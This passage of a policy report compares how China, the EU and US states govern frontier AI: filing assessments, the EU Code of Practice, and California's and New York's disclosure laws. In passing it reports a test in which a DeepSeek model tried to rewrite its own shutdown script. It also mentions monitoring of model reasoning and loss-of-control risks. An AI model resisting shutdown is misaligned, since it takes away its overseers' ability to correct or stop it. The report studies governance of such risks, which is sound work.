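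| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 288 refused (96%) |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 12 refused (4%) |

The chatbot passes every test, although 70 of its 1,000 hand-checked answers contained something on the list. The standard sets no pass rate for each risk, so those failures could all involve a few risks. If the bank has the minimum of 20 questions on harm to people's health, a random half of the bank will contain about ten of them, along with about 25 of the 50 questions on terrorism. The chatbot could have given bad answers to all of these roughly 35 questions, and they would make up only about half of its 70 failures.

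The result is even weaker evidence about dangerous capabilities. Suppose the same chatbot could guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus. The developer may never have written a question about that, since biological weapons aren't on the list of risks. If it did write one and the chatbot refused, the answer would count as clean, although the model would still have the knowledge and a skilled user might get it by rephrasing the request. If the chatbot gave full instructions, that would count as one bad answer in a thousand. The data filter would not help much either, because ordinary virology papers are neither illegal nor "unhealthy" in the standard's sense.

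The assessment measures how a model answers questions. The Chinese standard does not require an evaluation of dangerous capabilities, which would measure what someone could achieve with the model's help. Some of its security provisions would still be useful for a frontier model. They require developers to check models regularly for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), audit the code they build on, and keep the computers that train models separate from those that serve users.

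### How many services have filed

By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed the national filing, 446 of them during that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The 2026 figures come from notices that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issues every two months. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) covers January and February, and Digital Policy Alert also recorded the March and April additions. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) covers July and August, and the CAC gives the figures for the latest two months. The figures for 2024 and for May and June 2026 are calculated by subtraction.

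| Period | New filings | Total filings | New registrations | Total registrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To end of 2024 | 302 | 302 | 105 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 | 330 | 435 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 796 | 46 | 481 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 868 | 49 | 530 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 988 | 68 | 598 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 1,112 | 133 | 731 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 1,245 | 224 | 955 |

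There were 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Registrations grew even faster, with 520 in the same period. Most of these services are far from the frontier. The September and October filings include three services that run on mobile phones. The total counts services rather than developers, so one company can appear several times.

The CAC now completes more than two filings a day. It can do routine checks of documents and answers at that rate, especially with provincial offices doing the first round. Specialists need far longer to seriously evaluate a frontier model's hacking or biological abilities, so the CAC could not do this for every applicant. It would first need a way to identify the few models that warrant such an evaluation.

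### Frontier risks in binding rules

In 2024, TC260 warned providers about frontier risks. It told them to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons, but it attached no test or pass rate to this advice. The 2025 standard, which replaced the 2024 document as the basis for assessing services, omits the advice and contains no testable version of it. TC260 may have thought that a general warning did not belong in a list of testable requirements.

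The rules that bind developers deal with such risks only indirectly. The Cybersecurity Law amendment, in force since January 2026, gives regulators a legal basis for future rules on AI risks but does not require developers to test or report anything.

The ethics-review measures have more practical effect, since they apply to a project before it goes ahead. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), the draft required ethics committees only "where conditions permit", and the final text dropped that phrase. Organisations can outsource a review to a service centre, but the same centre cannot carry out both the first review and the expert review that certain high-risk projects need. The effect of the measures will depend largely on details that two government-linked institutes have yet to work out, including how reviewers should assess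 risk and what technical skills they need. Those skills matter because a committee of generalists could easily approve a dangerous project without understanding it.

Five agencies, led by the CAC, issued the companion rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that offer continuous emotional interaction. Providers must intervene when a user is at serious risk, for example of suicide, and notify a guardian or emergency contact. They may not offer minors virtual partners or virtual family members, and users under 14 need a parent's consent. Concordia AI notes that the final version is narrower than the draft, which covered all human-like AI and required a person to take over the conversation in an emergency. The rules address one danger that frontier researchers also worry about, a model's power to influence people who trust it. But coverage depends on the service's purpose,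 so a far more persuasive general assistant can fall outside the rules.

Rules for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf with little supervision, are at an earlier stage. In July 2026 China's standards authority approved work on a mandatory standard setting basic security requirements for agent applications, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from the national engineering centre 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心. Unlike GB/T standards, mandatory standards bind companies, so this one, which is still being drafted, could become the first Chinese technical standard to impose security duties specifically on agents.

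A general AI law might settle more, and in July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up work on one. Law professors at Nanjing University had proposed a short "basic law" in April, the third such draft by scholars. But two articles in state media that month argued that it was too early for a unified law, which would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

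### Frontier risks in guidance

Official guidance goes further than the binding rules. TC260 published the first AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and version 2.0 in September 2025. The framework catalogues risks and suggests technical and organisational responses. Version 2.0 made preventing loss of control a principle and addressed the danger that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 under the CAC's direction, with an updated list of risks and revised countermeasures. The framework shows what officials worry about and may guide later standards, but developers do not have to comply with it to obtain a filing number.

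China has also published a good deal of guidance on agents. A 90-page TC260 report identified 11 security threats and proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. It concentrated on near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but also recommended limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Seven further documents, GB/Z 185-2026, describe how agents from different companies should identify themselves, find one another and call tools. The National Engineering Research Centre for Industrial Control System Information Security Technology (工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心) describes these as guidance standards. An agreed identity code could one day help investigators trace an agent that has done damage, but its immediate purpose is to make products work together.

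Testing bodies are also developing, but they have no clear role in approving models. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in early 2025, is a network of existing research institutes and China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It does research and represents China in international discussions, but it cannot require developers to submit a model or delay its release. In July 2026 the authorities began building a national safety benchmark for AI models. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the benchmark would address concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations, the confident false statements that models sometimes make.

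### What developers have promised

The most detailed Chinese plans for testing dangerous capabilities come from outside the regulator. Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory publish a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework that sets red lines for the worst outcomes. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer of open-weight models, published a summary of its own policy, which refers to those red lines.

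DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area the company will compare a new model with others already available, as Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explained:

- A model in tier L1 is less capable than the strongest open-weight model, and DeepSeek may release it after the applicable safety tests.
- A model in tier L2 matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the best models that companies offer only through controlled services. It needs further analysis against the red lines, and safeguards.
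- A model in tier L3 matches or exceeds those leading models. DeepSeek may publish its weights only if tests show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines.

An ethics committee of at least seven members must approve the release of weights in the two higher tiers. For every model intended for open release, DeepSeek will run tests without the filters that protect its online service, because people who download the weights do not get those filters. About a week earlier, ChinaTechNews reported, Concordia AI had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them.

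One weakness of the tiers is that they depend on what competitors have released. If another company published an open-weight model that gave real help with a pathogen, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would fall in the lowest tier, L1. DeepSeek could fairly argue that withholding its model would achieve little when anyone could download the other one, but if several developers reasoned that way, each release would make the next easier to justify. The safety tests that apply even to L1 models would have to prevent that, and DeepSeek decides what counts as passing them. Liu doubted that companies would keep such promises once safety conflicted with commercial interests.

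Chinese developers rarely publish safety test results. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result specific to that model, and nine of those results were available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested many of the others privately. Companies that filed a service for the Chinese public will have given officials an assessment, but the public notices list the services without the results.

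### A real gate or a censorship check

Some observers think China's filing system already gives it what the US government lacks, a procedure that every covered service must complete before the public can use it. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) takes this view in its title, which refers to Anthropic's Mythos, a model known for its hacking ability. The system also gives officials regular contact with developers. Beijing had filed 216 models by late February 2026, and its one-to-one guidance for companies has cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). In January the city accounted for about 30% of the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). With so many of the country's developers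 filing there, the city's officials would know whom to contact if a model turned out to be dangerous.

Critics see the filing mainly as an extension of censorship. Human Rights in China, a campaign group, argues in its *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) that political requirements increasingly shape the design and operation of AI systems. The standard supports much of this argument. Its list of risks includes subversion and harm to the national image but not cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it sets the highest minimum number of test questions for political and discrimination risks. The criticism can go too far, since the standard also covers privacy, discrimination and defamation, which concern most governments. However, none of these is a catastrophic risk.

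The two readings are compatible. China has the power to hold back a service, at least one offered to its own public, although models that companies use only internally are exempt. But it lacks a test that officials could use to determine when a model is too dangerous to release. Shorter filing times and personal guidance make the procedure more convenient for companies, but they do not provide such a test.

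Filling this gap would probably not require a new law. The interim measures already call for a security assessment, and the authorities have revised the underlying requirements once in little more than a year. They could add evaluations for cyber and biological capabilities and reserve them for the strongest models, or ask companies such as DeepSeek to hand over the results of the tests they have promised to run. Officials would then need enough expertise to judge those results, which is harder than checking whether 900 of 1,000 answers are acceptable.

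## Safety documentation the European Union requires for the largest models

The EU requires developers of the largest models to document dangers that China's filing procedure leaves out, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Each developer decides how much risk is acceptable and justifies that decision to the AI Office, whereas China's standard fixes the pass rates.

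### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

*Article 53* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, applies to providers of all general-purpose models. They must document how they trained and tested a model and what the tests found. They must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

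Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, a category that normally begins at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. According to RGPD's *Article 55*, these providers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks from the models' development, release or use. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from attack.

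Article 55 requires providers to mitigate risk but does not specify how much may remain, and they have to hand over their technical documentation only when the AI Office or a national authority asks for it. The voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, addresses both gaps. It breaks the duties into steps, and signatories agree to send the AI Office their main safety documents without being asked.

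### What the AI Omnibus delayed

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, changed little for general-purpose models. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, according to the Commission. It also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material, effective 2 December 2026.

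The official text of Article 53, consolidated in late July 2026, shows no Omnibus amendment, and enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 as planned. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before 2 August 2025 comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more to supervise. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that, under the proposal, the office alone would supervise AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office that reads a model's safety report therefore also supervises the chatbot the same company builds on that model.

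### From a safety framework to a release decision

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last concerns systemic risk. Its chairs said in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they had drafted it assuming only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet these duties. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed the compute threshold within a few years. That would be a serious problem because the system depends on officials reading long technical reports.

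A signatory begins by writing a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company will assess and reduce systemic risks in its models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires the framework to include the company's criteria for acceptable risk and the safeguards it would need at each level of risk. The company must also forecast when its models will reach a higher level of risk than any of them has so far, and disclose whether governments or other outsiders influence decisions to proceed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has drafted an example for a hypothetical developer, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), based mainly on the Code and partly on California's law.

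The developer then works through each model in the following order.

1. **Identify the risks.** Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for others, including threats to public health and fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each could come about.
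2. **Evaluate the model.** The tests have to bring out the model's full abilities, so testers must be at least as good at getting results from it as the people who might misuse it. They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, and it generally requires outside evaluators as well as the company's own.
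3. **Compare the results with risk tiers.** A tier is a measurable level of capability, such as being able to guide a beginner through making a known pathogen. Each of the four compulsory risks needs at least one tier that the model has not reached. The developer adds a safety margin, since the tests may have missed something or users may get round the safeguards.
4. **Add safeguards.** The developer might filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or limit access to vetted users. It must also protect the weights against, among others, a group of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A model weaker than one that anyone can already download is exempt from the security measures.
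5. **Decide whether to proceed.** If the remaining risk is unacceptable by the developer's own criteria, it must hold the model back, restrict it or improve the safeguards, and then assess the risk again. This applies to further development and use as well as to release.

The company also has to decide who is responsible for this work. It can satisfy the Code by having a senior executive who does not also run research or product development monitor risk management. In October 2026, fifteen months after the Code was published, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published by the European Commission, was still examining how to interpret this part of the Code. The study includes a checklist for companies.

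### One model from notification to release

Suppose a company that has signed the Code plans its first model above the EU's compute threshold. The dates below are invented, but the intervals come from the Act and the Code.

| Date | What the developer does | What the AI Office holds |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | Learns that its planned training run will exceed 10^25 FLOP | Nothing |
| 25 January | Notifies the Commission, on the last permitted day | Compute estimate and the method behind it |
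| 22 February | Approves its framework, at the four-week limit | The same |
| 1 March | Sends the framework, at the limit of five business days | Risk tiers, criteria for acceptable risk, forecasts |
| May to August | Finishes training, evaluates the model and decides to release it | The same, unless officials ask for more |
| 1 September | Releases the model in the EU and sends its model report | Evaluation results, safeguards and the reasons for release |
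| 1 March 2028 | Sends a six-month update, if this is still among its most capable models | An updated report |
| 1 September 2028 | Completes its yearly review of the framework | Any revised framework, within five business days of approval |

The AI Office knows about the model more than seven months before release. The developer must keep an up-to-date description of its evaluations and their results, which officials can request, but it does not have to send the model report until the day of public release. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, in this case by 22 September. The developer must still send an interim report that gives its reasons for proceeding and describes any technical change that affects the wider risks, such as a much cheaper training method.

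This is much weaker than a licence. The Code gives officials no fixed period to study the report and object, whereas a Chinese regulator can refuse a filing number before a public service opens. But an AI Office official who read the framework in March would know which results were supposed to trigger stronger safeguards, and could ask in July whether the model had produced them.

The model report must include all evaluation results that help explain the systemic risks, an estimate of those risks with and without safeguards, and any available reports by outside evaluators. The developer must state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. It must outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models to do so.

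Officials also receive at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the model did something dangerous in 2% of runs, five random samples would have only about a 10% chance (1 − 0.98^5) of including such a run. With 200 samples, the chance would be about 98%. The developer must separately supply any run that matters to understanding a risk, and the AI Office can ask for a larger random sample. The AI Office should probably do so routinely, because otherwise it depends on the developer to notice which runs matter.

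### Who signed and who refused

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu are not on the list.

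Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. He was right that it adds detail, such as independent external evaluators, which Article 55 does not mention. But the Code is voluntary, and a company that thinks it goes too far can propose another way of meeting the same duties. Some legislators thought developers had benefited from the drafting. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said they had obtained "important concessions" and had no excuse for not upholding the result, according to the IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

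The Commission says companies that have not signed the Code are still bound by the Act and should expect closer supervision. The Act, as quoted in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, requires them to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". Under the Commission's guidelines, as Christoph describes them, they can also expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. Meta, for example, has not promised to send a model report by release day, so the AI Office has to ask it for the equivalent.

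The European Commission will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code, so they know which questions to prepare for. Signing is not a complete defence, however, because the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Formal European standards will offer stronger protection once they exist, because a company that meets them will be legally presumed to comply with the duties they cover. Signatories also have a joint taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which tries to keep them applying the Code consistently.

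### The technical compliance dialogues

In August 2025, a year before it could enforce the duties, the AI Office began receiving information from developers and holding "technical compliance dialogues" about how each company assesses and mitigates systemic risk. Most of the relevant providers had signed the Code and were putting it into practice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

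The Commission describes these talks as a "first tool of choice" and said it would continue them, if anything more intensively, after its enforcement powers began. Formal powers are for cases in which talks are not enough. This approach suits a new office that needs engineers to explain unfamiliar methods, and a company may discuss a weak test more openly when the immediate subject is not a fine. But in its account, the Commission does not identify any company or any practice that changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the talks made any model safer.

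Developers seem to have found the first year comfortable. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, called the supervision "very cooperative". The tone changed on 24 August 2026, when the AI Office issued formal questions. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55.

### When developers set the limit

The Code's main weakness is that developers choose their own risk tiers. Suppose that, in a harmless laboratory exercise that stands in for making a pathogen, 20% of beginners succeed without AI and 32% succeed with a model's help. If the developer set its next tier at an increase of 10 percentage points, its model has reached that tier, and the developer must apply the safeguards it promised.

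Another developer gets the same result but has set its tier at a doubling of the success rate, to 40%, which a five-point safety margin lowers to 35%. Its model is below the tier, so the company can release it with no new safeguards. Both tiers are measurable and describe a capability, as the Code requires. Each developer also has to justify its choice. The AI Office sees both frameworks and could challenge the more lenient one, but it has no official tier to compare them with.

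Developers also make less visible choices when they score their tests. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This was cautious, but a company that counted refusals as failures would report a weaker model from the same transcripts. OpenAI also reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released it, relying mainly on its alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as its developers intend. Better science alone could not settle whether releasing it on that basis was acceptable.

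Exemptions for "similarly safe or safer" models give developers more discretion. A developer can skip the external evaluation if a new model scores no higher than an older reference model on suitable benchmarks and raises no materially different danger. The reference can be a model released before the Code's publication, some of which never went through the Code's assessment, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

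Supporters of the design argue that fixed rules would soon be out of date. The Code instead requires "state-of-the-art" methods, so companies must improve their tests as researchers find better ones. Its chairs also wanted regular revisions, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. Even Martino Lena thinks that fixed safety standards may be the wrong goal. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers make such judgements, and require them to explain each one in a form that can be compared across companies.

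The argument about speed is convincing for test methods but much less so for the level of acceptable risk. The best way to measure how much a model helps with a pathogen may change every few months, but the number of deaths a society will tolerate does not. Aviation and nuclear power use explicit numerical risk thresholds, but developers' safety frameworks typically do not, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Such thresholds are hard to set for AI because nobody can reliably convert a 12-point gain in a laboratory exercise into the probability of an attack. The Code allows for this by accepting estimates as loose as "moderate". The AI Office could still publish minimum tiers for the four compulsory risks and revise them each year, which would at least stop two companies from drawing opposite conclusions from the same result.

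### How good the frameworks are

The best available assessment of developers' published safety frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria for identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. Scores were low, and the commitments were often too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do or to judge afterwards whether it had kept its word. The paper acknowledges that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

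Its criteria came from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power rather than from the Code, so a low score does not show a breach of EU rules. A low score is still a bad sign, because the AI Office needs the same clarity to hold a company to its framework. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared company practices with the Code's own measures in July 2025, before the duties applied. There are still few outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a lack of public information as one reason.

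The Code does little to relieve that shortage. Signatories give the AI Office their frameworks unredacted and their model reports with only the redactions that national security law requires. They have to publish summaries of these documents only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of a model's defences would help people break them, but it is harder to see why a company should keep its risk tiers secret.

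OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is both the public summary of its EU framework and the document that California's law requires. OpenAI (2026) says that a separate document, its Preparedness Framework, remains the basis for how it manages the most serious risks. Anyone who wants to know how OpenAI would decide on a dangerous model therefore has to read both, and still lacks the model report.

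The AI Office has the fuller documents but must largely trust that they are accurate. In November 2026, three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, raised this problem in an open letter to EU leaders, also signed by members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, the signatories argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results.

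## State disclosure laws and the federal dispute in the United States

California requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. The law gives state officials little beyond what anyone can find on the company's website, whereas the EU's AI Office receives safety documents that the public mostly cannot read. As of December 2026, California's law is the main American law in force written for frontier developers. New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has also enacted a law. Congress has passed nothing comparable.

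### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A year before signing it, he vetoed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of the same law. SB 53 omits SB 1047's requirement that developers build in a way to shut a model down and its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

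The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help cause the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The list omits harmful manipulation, which is one of the four compulsory risks in the EU's Code of Practice.

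A large frontier developer, meaning one that also passes the law's revenue test, must publish a framework that covers ten subjects. These include the capability thresholds at which the developer would consider a model potentially catastrophic, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased weights. The framework must also explain how the developer decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The developer must review the framework at least once a year.

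California's law sets no thresholds of its own. Its force comes from requiring developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which turns voluntary promises into legal duties. The requirement also gives companies a reason to promise less, since vague commitments are harder to break.

A developer can also change the commitments in its framework. Suppose the framework rules out releasing any model that raises beginners' success rate in a laboratory exercise by 10 percentage points, and a new model raises it by 12. The company could raise the threshold to 15 points on 1 March, release the model on 10 March, and wait until 31 March to publish the revised framework and its reasons for the change. An attentive reader might notice the change sooner, because the report published at release must summarise the risk assessment, but no official has the power to reject the new threshold.

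Before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, every frontier developer, large or not, must publish the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical report that many developers already publish with a new model, satisfies the requirement if it contains this information.

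Developers may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models.

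### What developers have published

OpenAI uses the same Frontier Governance Framework for California as for the EU. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before California's law took effect. Like OpenAI, it kept its older safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a separate document. The law requires companies to comply with the framework it makes them publish, so a stricter promise that appears only in the older policy is probably still voluntary. However, a company that misdescribed its practice in the older policy could still breach the rule against misleading statements.

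The law has had less effect on the reports that companies publish when they release a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were publishing system cards or model cards long before 2026, so a company that publishes a detailed card for a new model may only be continuing its earlier practice. The law should make more difference when a company would otherwise have published late. In March 2025, for example, Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public about three weeks before it published a model card. SB 53 now forbids such a delay for any model it covers.

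Outsiders would struggle to measure compliance across the industry. Each company posts its documents on its own website, and California keeps no public list of the developers its law covers. Someone who finds no framework from a laboratory cannot tell whether it has broken the law or never reached the compute and revenue thresholds.

### New York's law

New York's legislature first passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 in a much tougher form, which barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators had agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts that she attached a memorandum objecting that the act would impose broad obligations "without adequate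 specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, removed the ban on deployment. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that they replaced much of the text with California's but kept several of the original provisions.

The final version of New York's law closely follows California's in many respects, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) identifies a few important differences. The two laws compare as follows.

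| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Large developers publish it, follow it and review it yearly | Closely follows California |
| Report at release | All frontier developers, with risk summaries from large ones | Closely follows California |
| Statement of ownership | None | Large developers file one with the state |
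| Body that administers the law | Office of Emergency Services receives reports | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Enforcement | Attorney General | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General |
| Power to add detailed rules | Mostly the legislature | Department of Financial Services |

New York has put the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, in charge of its act. The department has broad authority to write rules under the act, so how strict the law becomes will depend largely on how it uses that authority. It could require more than California does without going back to the legislature. Its staff know how to supervise a company year after year, which California's emergency office does not normally do, but they would have to learn how to judge an evaluation of a model's biological or hacking abilities.

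According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*, the New York office may approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports. California's law has a similar provision.

### The federal reporting rule that never took effect

The federal government once planned to collect information at an earlier stage than either state. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, proposed a rule to implement the reporting requirement in President Biden's executive order. American companies would have had to notify the bureau every quarter of any training run or computing cluster above the order's thresholds, including any planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer.

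Under that schedule, a run due to start in May would normally have appeared in the report filed in January. SB 53 does not require a company to publish anything about a particular model until the company deploys it, which could be a year later.

The department never finalized the rule, and President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025. He signed his own order on frontier models in June 2026. In *Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026), Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, called it "a rehash" of proposals that included Biden's and said the administration was redoing "something it hastily dismantled in its first year". His criticism is only partly fair, because the June order arranges voluntary access to models before release and does not restore the compulsory quarterly reports.

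### The order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a light national standard. The order contrasted such a standard with "50 discordant State ones", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

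An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Federal law normally preempts, or displaces, state law only through an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation, so the order works indirectly. It directed the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for instance on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal rules. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify the state laws it considered onerous, and states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money.

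The task force would find SB 53 hard to overturn in court. The law has little federal law on frontier models to conflict with, and it does not favour Californian companies over others, the kind of discrimination courts usually look for in a challenge based on interstate commerce. The argument that California violates the First Amendment by compelling companies to speak about risk may be more promising, at least against the required summaries of risk assessments.

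Congress could settle the matter, but its first attempt failed in 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 against a measure to block state AI regulation. Sen. Mark Warner's office recalled that vote when the White House raised preemption again. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had criticised a ten-year preemption as "too blunt", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. He wanted Congress to require developers of powerful models to disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk.

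### The argument over state rules

Opponents of state rules argue that a developer normally releases one model for the whole country and cannot sensibly train a separate version for each state, so the strictest state in effect sets the rule for people who cannot vote there. They add that states could define the same terms differently, that compliance takes a larger share of a small firm's budget than of Google's, and that the time spent on it could help Chinese competitors. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, made the points about conflicting state laws and China on the Senate floor in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

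The patchwork of state laws on frontier models is still small. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, so a developer should be able to use most of the same documents in both states. The worry that state laws will diverge in the future is more reasonable. New York's regulator can now add its own rules, and in November 2026 California's government recommended baseline standards set by the state, which other states might not copy.

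The argument about small firms is a weak objection to these two laws. Developers below the revenue threshold do not have to publish a framework, and neither law covers a firm that stays under the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. A training run of that size takes about 69 million chip-hours on chips that sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, which would cost nearly $140 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Newer chips reduce that figure, but a company that can pay even a quarter of it can also afford to publish a short report on its website.

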